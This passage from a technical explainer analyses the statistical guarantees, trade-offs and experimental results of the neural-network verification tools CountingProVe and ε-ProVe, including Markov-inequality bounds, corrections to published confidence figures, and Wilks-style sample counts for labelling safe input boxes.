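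With β = 0.02, the cut after cell 4 gives a lower bound of 37.0% every time. After the bad cut, half the runs return 61.6%, which is far too high, and the other half return 12.3%. The smallest of ten estimates is too high only if all ten runs keep cells 1–8, a one in 1,024 chance. Otherwise the bound is 12.3%, which is valid but only a third of the actual rate. A cut after cell 12 would be worse because all six violations would be on one side, so half the runs would return zero and the bound would almost certainly be zero.

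The average is also correct if some paths are longer than others. Suppose that the exact counter can finish cells 9–16 at once, while cells 1–8 need another cut after cell 4. The two smaller parts contain three and two violations, so after two cuts the estimates are $4\times\frac{3}{16}=\frac{12}{16}$ and $4\times\frac{2}{16}=\frac{8}{16}$. A run reaches each of them with probability one quarter, and cells 9–16 with probability one half. The average is

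$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{2}{16}+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{12}{16}+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{8}{16}=\tfrac{6}{16}.$$

### Why the lower bound holds

Imagine that someone has fixed in advance every cut that a run might make, in every box that it might reach. The cuts form a tree, and the final boxes cover the region without overlap. Each violation σ lies in exactly one final box, at some depth $d(\sigma)$, and the run reaches that box with probability $2^{-d(\sigma)}$. If it does, the violation adds $2^{d(\sigma)}/|P|$ to the estimate, where $|P|$ is the number of points in the region. Write $X$ for the estimate without the tolerance factor. Its expected value is

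$$\mathbb{E}[X]=\sum_{\sigma\in\Gamma}2^{-d(\sigma)}\cdot\frac{2^{d(\sigma)}}{|P|}=\frac{|\Gamma|}{|P|}=\mathrm{VR}.$$

The two powers of two cancel for each violation separately, so the average doesn't depend on where the cuts fall or how deep the boxes are. In practice the cuts depend on random samples and the stopping point depends on a time limit, but the average stays the same as long as neither depends on future coin tosses. A sampler that kept producing the same few violations would lead to poor cuts but wouldn't change the average.

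The published proofs use a slightly different argument, which needs a repair. Gomes and colleagues first fix the number of cuts $s$ and then give every violation a survival probability of $2^{-s}$, and Marzari and colleagues follow them. This is correct if every run makes the same number of cuts. If the number varies, $s$ can give information about which cells the run kept. In the example with two depths, a run that stops after one cut must have kept cells 9–16, so the violation in cell 12 has survived and the other five have not. The expected estimate is 2/16 for runs with one cut and 10/16 for runs with two, and only the average over all runs is 6/16. The theorem is still correct, as the argument by individual violations shows.

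The next step uses Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has mean $\mu$, the chance that it exceeds $k\mu$ is less than $1/k$, since otherwise those large values alone would push the mean above $\mu$. One run of CountingProVe returns $2^{-\beta}X$. This exceeds the true rate only if $X$ exceeds $2^{\beta}\,\mathrm{VR}$, so

$$\Pr\big[2^{-\beta}X>\mathrm{VR}\big]<2^{-\beta}.$$

If the network has no violations, every estimate is zero and the bound is correct. Otherwise, the smallest of $t$ estimates is too high only if all of them are. The runs are independent, so the chance of that is less than $2^{-\beta t}$. Marzari and colleagues use $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, which gives $2^{-7}$, or 0.78%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the repetitions, since a single run with $\beta = 0.02$ may give an estimate that is too high up to 98.6% of the time.

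By the same argument, for any factor $c\ge1$, the chance that the reported bound exceeds $c$ times the true rate is less than $(2^{\beta}c)^{-t}$. With the same settings, the chance that it exceeds 1.05 times the true rate is less than $3\times10^{-10}$. A false bound can still be far off, though. In the 16-cell example with the cut after cell 8, the bound is false only if every run keeps cells 1–8, and it is then 61.6%, while the true rate is 37.5%.

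### Why Markov's inequality is used

Markov's inequality is weak because it uses only a random quantity's mean. Hoeffding's inequality usually gives much better results for averages, but it needs a limit on how large a single value can be. For CountingProVe, that limit is enormous because, if nothing is known about the quality of the cuts, all the violations could end up in the same final box. For Model_2_56, with 17 cuts and a true rate of 55.22%, the largest possible estimate is then $2^{17}\times0.5522$, or about 72,000, even though a rate can't exceed 1. Hoeffding's inequality would require about $10^{14}$ runs to place the average within one percentage point of the truth with 99% confidence.

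Chebyshev's inequality needs the variance instead, which is also unknown and risky to estimate from the runs themselves. Gomes and colleagues ran a version of their counter that chose variables at random, on a formula with $1.69\times10^7$ solutions. The running average stayed far too low for hundreds of runs, until run 903 returned $2.1\times10^9$, more than 100 times the true count. Run 1,756 returned $4.3\times10^9$. Anyone who had estimated the variance after 900 runs would have missed the values that contribute most to it. With well-balanced variables, the average approached the true count much faster, but the guarantee must hold even when the cuts are bad.

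*Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) also uses Markov's inequality, for the related problem of bounding the probability of a set of observations in a model of linked random variables. With Chebyshev's or Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to that probability. Markov's inequality gives a valid lower bound even from a single sample, but doesn't limit how far the bound falls below the true probability. Hash-based counters can do better because they randomize more thoroughly. Klebanov and colleagues use a hash function that places any three solutions independently of one another, so they can apply a Chernoff–Hoeffding bound to a single random bucket of solutions.

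Without further assumptions, there is little room to improve on the guarantee. Suppose that six rounds of cuts produce 64 final boxes, of which one has no violations and the other 63 share them equally. A run reaches one of those 63 boxes with probability 98.4% and then returns 64/63 of the true rate, which is 1.6% too high. The tolerance factor removes only 1.4%, so the run fails. Markov's inequality allowed for failure in 98.6% of runs, so it was almost exactly right. All 350 runs fail together with probability 0.40%, compared with the guaranteed limit of 0.78%. (The false bound would exceed the true rate by only 0.2% of its value.)

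### The minimum and better ways to combine runs

When the smallest of the 350 estimates is used, the failure probabilities of the separate runs multiply, so scaling that estimate by 0.986 is enough to bring the overall failure probability down to $2^{-7}$. The average is likely to be much closer to the truth, but it has the same mean as a single estimate, so with the same scaling Markov's inequality only limits its failure probability to 98.6%. Reaching $2^{-7}$ would require dividing the average by 128.

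However, unless the estimates are very similar, the minimum tends to fall as the number of runs $t$ increases. More runs then give more confidence but a looser bound. Gogate and colleagues note that reducing the scaling at the same time can offset the drop. In CountingProVe, this means lowering $\beta$ so that $\beta t$ stays the same.

Gomes and colleagues suggest dividing the runs into groups, averaging within each group, and taking the smallest average. The expected value of each average is still the true count, so with $t$ groups the failure probability is at most $2^{-\beta t}$, as before. They used groups of two for Latin squares and groups of three for another puzzle.

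One of the methods that Gogate and colleagues describe, based on products of estimates, would improve CountingProVe without any additional runs. Let $X_1,\dots,X_t$ be the unscaled estimates from $t$ independent runs. Each ratio $X_i/\mathrm{VR}$ has a mean of 1, and so does the product of all of them. Applying Markov's inequality to the product shows that

$$L=2^{-\beta}\,(X_1X_2\cdots X_t)^{1/t}$$

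exceeds the true rate with probability less than $2^{-\beta t}$. This is the same guarantee as for the minimum, with the geometric mean in its place, and the geometric mean is never smaller than the minimum. In the 16-cell example with the cut after cell 8, suppose that half of the 350 runs return 10/16 and half return 2/16. The lower bound rises from 12.3% to 27.6%, while the true rate is 37.5%.

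A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The full method partly guards against this by calculating a bound from the first run, another from the first two, and so on, with stronger scaling for the shorter series. It then takes the largest bound, so a zero near the end of the series does little harm. The failure probability for this maximum is still at most $2^{-\beta t}$, provided that the order of the runs does not depend on their results.

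Another option is to reduce the spread of the estimates. *Leveraging Belief Propagation, Backtrack Search, and Statistics for Model Counting* (Kroc, Sabharwal and Selman, 2008) does this by replacing the fair coin with a biased one. If the coin selects a part with probability $q$, the counter divides by $q$ instead of doubling, and the average is still correct for any $q$ between 0 and 1. In the example, a coin that selects cells 1–8 with probability 5/6 would return $\frac{5}{16}\div\frac56=\frac{6}{16}$ on one side and $\frac{1}{16}\div\frac16=\frac{6}{16}$ on the other, so both sides would give the same estimate despite the bad cut. CountingProVe instead moves the cut to suit a fair coin, which has the same effect as long as the sampled violations are representative.

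Kroc and colleagues also run a solver before each toss to check that both values of the variable leave at least one solution. If one value leaves none, the counter takes the other without tossing or doubling. CountingProVe could use its verifier in the same way, but the published version relies on sampling to find violations in both parts. If violations are so rare that sampling finds none, it cuts at random, and many runs will probably end in a box with no violations and return zero.

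### The upper bound and the confidence of the interval

For an upper bound on the unsafe rate, CountingProVe negates the output condition, runs again to get a lower bound on the safe rate, and subtracts that bound from one. The upper bound is too low exactly when the bound on the safe rate is too high, so its failure probability is also less than $2^{-\beta t}$.

In the 16-cell example, ten cells are safe, and a cut after cell 10 leaves five of them on each side. With β = 0.02, every run then gives a lower bound of 61.6% on the safe rate, so the violation rate is at most 38.4%. The cut after cell 4 gave a lower bound of 37.0% on the violation rate, so the interval is 37.0% to 38.4%. The two bounds need separate runs because the best cut for violations is rarely the best for safe inputs.

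The same trick is useless for most Boolean formulas, as Kroc and colleagues explain, because the solutions are usually a tiny fraction of all assignments. With β = 0.02, even a perfectly balanced count of the non-solutions falls 1.4% short, and for a formula with 9,000 variables, 1.4% of all assignments is far more than the number of solutions. An upper bound that is a percentage point or two too high is still informative for a network that is unsafe on a third of its region, but it is almost useless for a network with a violation rate of one in a million.

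Marzari and colleagues combine the two bounds in their Lemma 4, which gives the interval a confidence of at least $1-2^{-\beta t}$, the same as for each end. As explained earlier, the union bound guarantees only $1-2^{\,1-\beta t}$, or 98.4% with their settings. Allowing for the independence of the two sets of runs would raise this figure by less than 0.01 percentage points. For an interval with failure probability δ, the number of repetitions per end must be at least

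$$t\ge\frac{1+\log_2(1/\delta)}{\beta},$$

which gives the 383 repetitions mentioned earlier for 99% confidence. One end alone would need 333.

The error is larger at lower confidence levels. Marzari and colleagues also report intervals with 85% confidence, using β = 0.02 and $t=137$. Each end of the interval can fail with probability 15.0%, so the guaranteed confidence is about 70%.

Correcting the published 99% intervals does not require new runs. The smallest unscaled estimate doesn't depend on β, so a slightly larger β can be applied afterwards, as long as it is chosen from the formula and not from the results. With $t=350$, β = 0.02184 is enough, and it lowers the lower bounds on the unsafe and safe shares by about 0.13% of their values. The interval for Model_2_20, from 19.7% to 22.6%, would become roughly 19.67% to 22.70%.

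Marzari's thesis repeats the lemma without this correction and still gives the confidence for β = 0.02 and $t=350$ as 99%. It does change the original paper's description of the counting problem from #P-complete to #P-hard, so it no longer claims that the problem belongs to #P.

### What the exact count contributes

The proof that the estimate is correct on average uses the exact count only to get the number of violations in the last box right. An estimate of that number with the correct average would also work. For example, CountingProVe could draw one random point from the last box and record a violation rate of 100% if the point is unsafe and 0% if it is safe. The expected estimate would still be the true violation rate, and the guarantee would hold without a verifier. This would be a form of importance sampling, the technique Gogate and colleagues use, which draws some points with higher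 probability than others and divides each result by the probability of drawing that point.

However, the bound would usually be worthless. If half of the last box is unsafe, about half of the draws return zero, and a single zero among 350 runs makes the minimum zero. An exact count tightens the bound by removing the randomness within the last box. Any correct exact counter also gives the same answer for the same random seed. Marzari and colleagues ran the network Model_5_95 with three exact counters and the same seed, and all three produced an interval from 92.42% to 96.22%.

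The last box can contain very few grid points. Each point survives $s$ coin tosses with probability $2^{-s}$, so the last box contains $|P|/2^s$ points on average, wherever the cuts fall. The main experiments used a grid with steps of 0.001. For Model_2_56, this grid has 1,002,001 points, and about eight are left after 17 cuts. With five inputs, about 29 are left after 45 cuts. Running the network on each remaining point would give an exact count without a verifier. For Model_2_56, one could run the network on the whole grid, which has fewer points than the 1.5 million samples that Marzari and colleagues used to find each median. With five inputs, the grid has about $10^{15}$ points, so running the network on all of them is infeasible. A verifier becomes necessary in the last box if the box is large, the grid is very fine or the inputs are continuous.

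An incomplete verifier sometimes fails to reach a decision on a box that is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. Marzari and colleagues warn that this can inflate the count. Suppose the counter treats every piece it can't prove safe as unsafe, and this makes the average estimate 2% too high in relative terms. With β = 0.02, the tolerance factor allows for only 1.4%, so Markov's inequality no longer provides a guarantee, and more repetitions don't help. The upper bound on the violation rate has the same problem if the counter treats undecided pieces as safe when it counts safe inputs, because overestimating the safe rate makes the bound too low. Both errors make the interval narrower than it should be.

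The counter can handle undecided pieces by leaving them out of both counts. For the lower bound, it adds up only the pieces it has proved wholly unsafe, and for the upper bound only those it has proved wholly safe. Each average is then at most the true rate, so Markov's inequality still applies and both bounds remain valid. With well-balanced cuts, the interval widens by roughly the share of the region that the verifier can't decide.

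## How tolerance, confidence and running time trade off in CountingProVe

Users of CountingProVe choose the tolerance factor β and the number of repetitions $t$. Together, these settings determine the confidence, much of the running time and the smallest width the interval can normally have. Two formulas describe the trade-off, and the published experiments are detailed enough to test them.

### Two formulas

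The smallest of $t$ estimates is too high with probability less than $2^{-\beta t}$. For a failure probability of δ at one end of the interval, the number of repetitions is therefore

$$t=\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

At 99% confidence, this gives 333 repetitions for β = 0.02, 67 for β = 0.1 and only 5 for β = 1.5.

A larger β saves time but widens the interval. In the ideal case, every cut leaves exactly half the violations on each side, and in the runs for the other end, exactly half the safe inputs. Every run then returns the true rate before the tolerance factor scales it down. The lower bound is $2^{-\beta}\,\mathrm{VR}$ and the upper bound is $1-2^{-\beta}\,\mathrm{SR}$, so the width is

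$$w=1-2^{-\beta}(\mathrm{SR}+\mathrm{VR})=1-2^{-\beta}.$$

The interval has the same width $w$ whatever the true rate is, but the rate determines how much of the interval lies above and below it. The lower bound is too low by $w\cdot\mathrm{VR}$ and the upper bound is too high by $w\cdot\mathrm{SR}$. With β = 0.02, $w$ is 1.38 percentage points. If 1% of the region is unsafe, the lower bound is off by 0.014 points and the upper bound by 1.36.

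For small β, $w$ is close to $\beta\ln 2$, and the two formulas combine into

$$t\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{w}.$$

Halving the width doubles the number of runs. A width of 0.1 points at 99% confidence requires about 4,600 repetitions for each end.

### A test on a network with a known rate

Marzari and colleagues varied β and $t$ on Model_2_56, whose true violation rate is 55.22%. These are their results at a stated confidence of 99%.

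| β | $t$ | Minimum width (points) | Interval | Measured width (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 1.4 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.37 | 34 minutes |
| 0.1 | 70 | 6.7 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 7.81 | 8 minutes |
| 1.5 | 5 | 64.6 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 64.96 | 32 seconds |

For the two larger values of β, the tolerance accounts for nearly all of the interval's width. Without the tolerance factor, the smallest of the five estimates behind the widest interval was 54.8% for the unsafe share and 44.3% for the safe share, each within about half a point of the true value. So 32 seconds was enough for an accurate estimate, and the rest of the half hour was spent proving that it was accurate.

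The minimum also tends to fall with more runs in these results. If the cuts were perfect, the smallest unsafe and safe estimates, without the tolerance factor, would add up to 100%. They add up to 99.1% with five repetitions, 98.8% with 70 and 98.0% with 350. This loss is small compared with the gain from a lower β.

Reducing the confidence saves time but doesn't narrow the interval, because δ does not appear in the formula for the width. With β fixed at 0.02, lowering the stated confidence from 99% to 85% reduced the repetitions from 350 to 137 and the time from 34 minutes to 14, while the width went from 3.37 to 3.48 points. To use a lower confidence to narrow the interval, the user would have to keep all 350 repetitions and reduce β. At 85% confidence for each end, β could be 0.0078, which gives a minimum width of 0.54 points.

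On this network, each repetition takes about six seconds for both ends of the interval together. The exact counter took 196 minutes, enough time for about 2,000 repetitions. At 99% confidence, that many repetitions give an interval at least 0.23 points wide, so getting a narrower one would take longer than the exact count.

### Samples per median

The remaining width depends on how well the cuts balance the violations, and so on the number of points $m$ that CountingProVe samples to find each median. A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose that $v$ of the $m$ points are violations. Sampling error in their median typically changes the estimate by a relative $1/\sqrt v$ at each cut. Over $s$ cuts, the errors build up to about $\sqrt{s/v}$, provided that the share of violations stays roughly the same from box to box. The smallest of 350 estimates is typically 2.9 standard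 deviations below the average, so the lower bound should be close to

$$2^{-\beta}\cdot\mathrm{VR}\cdot e^{-2.9\sqrt{s/v}}.$$

The same formula, with safe points in place of violations, gives the upper bound. The next table compares the resulting widths with those Marzari and colleagues measured on Model_2_56, using β = 0.02, 350 repetitions and 17 preliminary cuts.

| Samples $m$ | Interval | Measured width (points) | Calculated width (points) | Time |
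|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 52.59% to 66.36% | 13.8 | 3.7 | 13 minutes |
| 1 million | 51.45% to 57.2% | 5.74 | 3.0 | 24 minutes |
| 1.5 million | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.37 | 2.7 | 34 minutes |
| 3 million | 53.41% to 56.63% | 3.21 | 2.3 | 40 minutes |
| 5 million | 54.17% to 56.42% | 2.24 | 2.1 | 60 minutes |

The calculation works well for 5 million samples but is far too optimistic for 500,000, mostly because of the upper bound of 66.36%. A single very unbalanced descent is enough to make a minimum too low, and the calculation allows only for small errors at each cut. All five intervals contain the true rate.

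Sampling also takes up most of the time. Reducing $m$ from 1.5 million to 500,000 saved 21 of the 34 minutes, so sampling took at least 21 minutes if the last boxes took about as long to count in both cases. With 17 cuts, 350 repetitions and 1.5 million samples per median, CountingProVe draws about 9 billion points for each end of the interval.

### Cuts, exact counters and rounding

The number of preliminary cuts $s$ has less influence on the width. On Model_2_56, raising $s$ from 17 to 22 reduced the width from 3.37 to 3.26 points and increased the time from 34 to 50 minutes. On Model_5_95, raising it from 45 to 79 reduced the width from 4.5 to 3.8 points and increased the time from 121 to 150 minutes. Differences in width this small could be due to chance.

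For a given random seed, the choice of exact counter affects only the running time. On Model_2_56 with 22 cuts, ProVe, which runs on a graphics card, took 50 minutes and BaB took 60. On Model_5_95 with 79 cuts, ProVe took 150 minutes, a third program, NSVerify, took 180, and BaB took 185.

Marzari writes in the thesis that CountingProVe's efficiency depends strongly on the exact solver. The effect is fairly modest in these comparisons because the last boxes are tiny. With 22 cuts there are 4.2 million possible last boxes, about four times the number of grid points. A better solver helps more if it can handle larger boxes, since CountingProVe then needs fewer cuts and fewer samples. In their follow-up, Marzari and colleagues used the faster exact counter described earlier to handle larger boxes. The time to compute a lower bound on three ACAS Xu networks fell from 124–143 minutes to 45–59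 minutes.

The last setting is how many decimal places CountingProVe rounds the inputs to. For property φ2 on ACAS Xu, the average width was 64.8 points with one decimal place, 2.83 with three and 2.2 with five. The average time rose from 213 minutes to 242 and then 315. On a coarse grid, a narrow interval contains only a few values, so there may be no cut that divides the violations evenly. Rounding also changes what CountingProVe estimates, because the violation rate on a coarse grid can differ from the unsafe share of the volume.

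### The main results

For the main experiments, Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02, 350 repetitions and three decimal places. They used 1.5 million samples per median for the small random networks and 3 million for ACAS Xu. Everything ran on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-9700K processor and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super graphics card.

| Network | Exact rate | Interval | Width (points) | Time |
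|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 20.78% | 19.7% to 22.6% | 2.9 | 42 minutes |
| Model_2_56 | 55.22% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.37 | 34 minutes |
| Model_2_68 | 68.05% | 66.21% to 69.1% | 2.89 | 45 minutes |
| Model_5_09 | unknown | 8.42% to 13.2% | 4.78 | 122 minutes |
| Model_5_50 | unknown | 48.59% to 52.22% | 3.63 | 124 minutes |
| Model_5_95 | unknown | 91.73% to 96.23% | 4.50 | 121 minutes |
| Model_10_76 | unknown | 74.25% to 77.23% | 2.98 | 300 minutes |
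| ACAS Xu on φ2, average of 34 networks | unknown | varies | 2.83 | 242 minutes |

(The original table gives a width of 3.98 points for Model_10_76, but the two ends are 2.98 points apart.)

With two inputs, CountingProVe was about five times as fast as the exact counter. With five or ten, it finished in two to five hours, while the exact counter had not finished after 24 hours. The interval hardly widens as the number of inputs grows, which fits the formula for $w$. Across the 34 ACAS Xu networks, the width ranged from 2.31 to 4.56 points. Marzari and colleagues point out that the repetitions could run in parallel because they are independent. A single descent on ACAS Xu takes about 21 seconds, so with enough hardware the four-hour run could take less than a minute.

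The faster exact counter later made it possible to check three of the ACAS Xu intervals against the true rates. The table also shows the intervals from the rough calculation above for 45 cuts and 3 million samples.

| ACAS Xu network | Exact rate on φ2 | Published interval | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.43% | 1.3% to 3.61% | 1.28% to 3.89% |
| 4_9 | 0.15% | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.11% to 2.63% |
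| 5_8 | 2.2% | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.01% to 4.64% |

All three published intervals contain the true rate. The lower bounds are within a quarter of a percentage point of it, while the upper bounds are more than two percentage points too high. For network 4_9, the upper bound is 17 times the true rate, so using the midpoint of the interval as an estimate would overstate the rate ninefold.

Ranking networks by their upper bounds can also be misleading. The interval is 0.45% to 5.01% for network 2_1 and 2.35% to 5.22% for network 2_7. The upper bounds are almost equal, but the lower bounds suggest that the networks may be very different. Because they overlap, these intervals don't show which network is safer, although Marzari and colleagues propose choosing between networks as one use of CountingProVe.

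In the follow-up, Marzari and colleagues also tested networks that steer a mobile robot. Three have nine inputs and two hidden layers of 16 nodes, and a fourth has 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 64. The exact rates of unsafe inputs are between 20.88% and 27.98%, and CountingProVe's lower bounds are 4% to 7% lower in relative terms. CountingProVe's speed advantage is smaller on these networks. For one of the nine-input networks, the improved exact counter finished in 3 hours and 12 minutes, while the original CountingProVe took just over two hours for the lower bound alone, so computing both bounds would have taken longer than finding the exact rate. With the improved counter inside CountingProVe, the lower bound took 47 minutes.

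### Networks with no violations

The published list of 34 networks that fail φ2 includes network 3_3, although it has no violations. The complete verifier α-β-CROWN proved this in 74 seconds. After 245 minutes, CountingProVe returned an interval of 0% to 2.54%, which is correct but does not rule out that one input in forty is unsafe.

The width formula explains most of this result. If every input is safe, a run with perfect cuts estimates the safe rate at 100%. The tolerance factor lowers this to 98.62%, so the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.38%. Even an exact count of the entire region wouldn't lower this bound, because CountingProVe as published applies the tolerance factor to that count too. A sensible change would be to return the unscaled exact rate whenever the count finishes before the first cut.

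The rest comes from the medians. The median of 3 million points drawn uniformly at random from an interval is typically off the middle by about 0.03% of the interval's length. Over 45 cuts and 350 repetitions, this lowers the smallest estimate to about 1.1% below the average and raises the upper bound to 2.48%. Marzari and colleagues also ran CountingProVe on φ3 for five ACAS Xu networks, all of which satisfy the property. The upper bounds ranged from 2.26% to 2.88%, averaging 2.48%, and each run took over three and a half hours.

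A smaller β would lower the upper bound but greatly increase the running time. To show with 99% confidence that at most one input in a million is unsafe, CountingProVe would need about 4.6 million descents, even with perfect cuts. At 21 seconds each, these would take three years on the same computer. It therefore makes sense to run a complete verifier first and start counting only if it finds a violation or runs out of time.

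A lower bound of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that there are no violations or that at least one of the 350 runs ended in a box without any. For network 3_2, CountingProVe returned an interval of 0% to 2.50%, which looks just like the result for 3_3. But a positive lower bound proves that violations exist, because the exact counter must have found some in the last box of every run.

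### Does CountingProVe run in polynomial time?

Marzari and colleagues argue that CountingProVe can run in polynomial time if the time limit for each attempt at an exact count and the number of samples per median are both polynomial in the problem size $N$, and each cut shrinks the problem by at least a fixed fraction. After a number of cuts proportional to $\log N$, the last box then has constant size, so even an exponential-time verifier can handle it quickly. The thesis repeats this argument.

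Whether cutting a box shrinks the problem depends on what $N$ measures. To choose the number of preliminary cuts, Marzari and colleagues take $N$ to be the number of grid points and recommend about $\log_2 N-1$ cuts, which leave two points on average. For a grid with five inputs and a thousand values each, this means about 49 cuts. The condition then holds as long as the cuts are reasonably even, but the last step only runs the network on a few points.

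With continuous inputs, splitting never reaches a last grid point. A smaller box usually fixes the state of more ReLU nodes, but not necessarily enough to make verification easy. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification can be just as hard on a tiny region as on the whole input space. In a network with one hidden layer and no added constants, multiplying the input by any positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding suitable constants moves this point from the origin to the inside of any chosen box. Deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-complete for such networks, so the question remains hard however small the box is.

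This result rules out the assumption that a small enough box is always easy. It doesn't mean that most runs are slow, because a random descent would rarely end in the box around that one point.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and a large network can have far more of these regions than a few dozen halvings can separate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit of the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions for $d$ inputs and $\ell$ layers with up to $n$ nodes in each hidden layer. For an ACAS Xu network, this limit is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. If there were that many regions, spread evenly, 45 halvings would still leave about $10^{37}$ in each box. Real networks may have far fewer, and in the experiments the last boxes were manageable for ACAS Xu. The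 same paper also proves that, if the number of layers can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input.

Even when CountingProVe runs in polynomial time, it does not avoid the hardness of counting, because the theorem allows a lower bound of zero for any network. If a polynomial-time version returned a positive bound at least half the time for every network with violations, it would solve 3-SAT in randomised polynomial time with one-sided error, since a positive bound proves that a violation exists. NP would then equal RP. For example, a formula with 40 variables and a single satisfying assignment translates into a network with one violation among $2^{40}$ inputs. Each coin toss has a one-half chance of discarding that violation. If every run makes at least one cut, the chance that all 350 runs keep the violation is at most $2^{-350}$, so the lower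 bound is almost certain to be zero.

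## ε-ProVe: boxes judged by samples

CountingProVe estimates how much of a region is unsafe, but not where the unsafe inputs are. A developer needs their locations to retrain the network on them or block its actions there. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore addresses the task of listing non-overlapping boxes that cover as much of the safe part of the region as possible. No side of a box may be shorter than a resolution ε, and ideally no box contains a violation. The boxes' total volume then gives an estimated lower bound on the safe rate.

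An exact list of the safe areas would also give the exact count, so listing them exactly is at least as hard as counting. The paper's algorithm, ε-ProVe, instead returns boxes that, with high probability, are almost wholly safe.

### The algorithm

ε-ProVe works through the whole region and classifies every box using samples alone, unlike CountingProVe, which is listed next to it in the code repository *ProbVerNet* (lmarza). Despite its name, ε-ProVe does not run the exact counter ProVe or any other complete verifier.

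ε-ProVe first adds an output node to the network. Its value is at least 0 if the output condition holds and negative if it doesn't. For example, if the output $y_1$ must not exceed $y_2$, the new node computes $y_2-y_1$. The algorithm then starts with the whole region as a single box and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw $n$ points uniformly from the box and run the network on each.
2. If all $n$ outputs are safe, label the box safe.
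3. If all $n$ outputs are unsafe, label the box unsafe.
4. If the outputs are mixed, cut the box in two and treat each part in the same way, with new samples. If the box has already reached the resolution ε, leave it unlabelled.

In the earlier region of 16 cells, cells 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 12 are unsafe. We assume that the samples from a mixed box always include both safe and unsafe inputs. If ε-ProVe halves boxes down to single cells, it returns six safe boxes: cells 13–16, cells 9–10, and the single cells 3, 5, 8 and 11. Together they fill 10/16 of the region, which is the true safe rate. If it stops at boxes of two cells, four mixed boxes remain unlabelled and the safe boxes cover only 6/16 of the region.

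Leaving out mixed boxes keeps the estimate low, but samples can also miss violations. To illustrate the labelling, Marzari and colleagues draw two points from the unit square. The added node returns 8 and 5, so ε-ProVe labels the whole square safe. But a square that is only 10% safe would pass with probability $0.1^2$, or 1%, so we can say with 99% confidence only that at least a tenth of the square is safe.

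### How many samples a box needs

Let $p$ be the safe share of a box, and suppose that it is below the required purity $R$. The chance that $n$ independent draws are all safe is then

$$p^n<R^n .$$

To keep the chance of a false "safe" label below δ, we need $R^n\le\delta$, or

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln R}.$$

With $R=0.995$ and δ = 0.001, this gives 1,379 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs, the size of the network or the shape of the unsafe area.

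This is the simplest case of a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Wilks asked how much of a population lies above the smallest of $n$ random draws. That share is at most $x$ with probability $x^n$, so it is at least $R$ with probability $1-R^n$. A bound of this kind is called a tolerance limit. Marzari and colleagues apply it to the smallest and largest of the $n$ outputs, which give an estimated output range for the box. The label depends only on the signs of these two values, so the argument about $p^n$ is enough for labelling. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) point out in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that the result limits how many inputs have outputs outside the estimated range, but not how far outside those outputs fall.

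Wilks' method has become popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits existing regulatory frameworks, according to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (Porter, 2019). The paper also discusses limits based on values other than the most extreme one. ε-ProVe could similarly label a box safe despite one unsafe sample, which would avoid splitting some large boxes with very few violations. In the example that follows, this would require about 3,815 samples per box instead of 3,216.

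ε-ProVe labels many boxes, and all the labels should be right at once. For $m$ boxes and an overall confidence of $1-\delta$, Marzari and colleagues require

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\!\big(1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}\big)}{\ln R}.$$

For small δ, this is almost the same as giving each box a failure probability of δ/$m$. With $R=0.995$, 99.9% confidence and 10,000 boxes, the allowed failure probability per box is about one in ten million, which requires 3,216 samples per box. Marzari and colleagues give 3,250 and use 3,500 in their experiments. Ten times as many boxes would require only about 460 more samples per box.

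### From pure boxes to a bound on the safe rate

The paper's main result, Theorem 4, has two parts. Under the purity part, at most a share $1-R$ of each "safe" box is unsafe, with the chosen confidence. The total volume of the boxes is therefore not a strict lower bound on the safe volume. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unsafe and the unsafe inputs are spread evenly over the region. The first 3,500 samples then have a 70% probability of missing them all, in which case ε-ProVe returns the whole region as one safe box and reports a safe rate of 100%, although the true rate is 99.99%.

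To correct for this, let $V$ be the share of the region that the safe boxes fill, and $U$ the share that the unsafe boxes fill. At least a share $R$ of each has the right label, so

$$R\,U\;\le\;\mathrm{VR}\;\le\;1-R\,V .$$

In the example, the upper bound on the violation rate becomes 0.5%, which is correct. When $R=0.995$, this interval is half a percentage point wide even if ε-ProVe labels the entire region, and unlabelled boxes widen it.

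A second round of sampling can give a tighter bound on the total unsafe volume in the boxes judged safe. This round draws new points uniformly from all those boxes together. If 100,000 points are all safe, then with 99.9% confidence at most 0.007% of the combined volume is unsafe. If some are unsafe, an ordinary confidence bound for a proportion applies instead. The list of boxes is final before this round begins, so the calculation needs no allowance for the number of boxes. The bound applies only to the boxes combined, and a much larger fraction of an individual small box could be unsafe.

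### Counting every tested box

Theorem 4 only requires $m$ to be at least the number of boxes returned with either label. This minimum is too low, because a box is returned when it passes a test, and every test gives an impure box a chance to pass.

Suppose a developer expects to get one safe box and therefore draws 1,379 samples per test, but the violations are so finely spread that every box is just under 99.5% safe. Each test then has about a 0.1% chance of a false pass, so after 1,000 tests there is a 63% chance that at least one box has passed. The list would probably contain only one or two boxes, all of them below the promised 99.5%.

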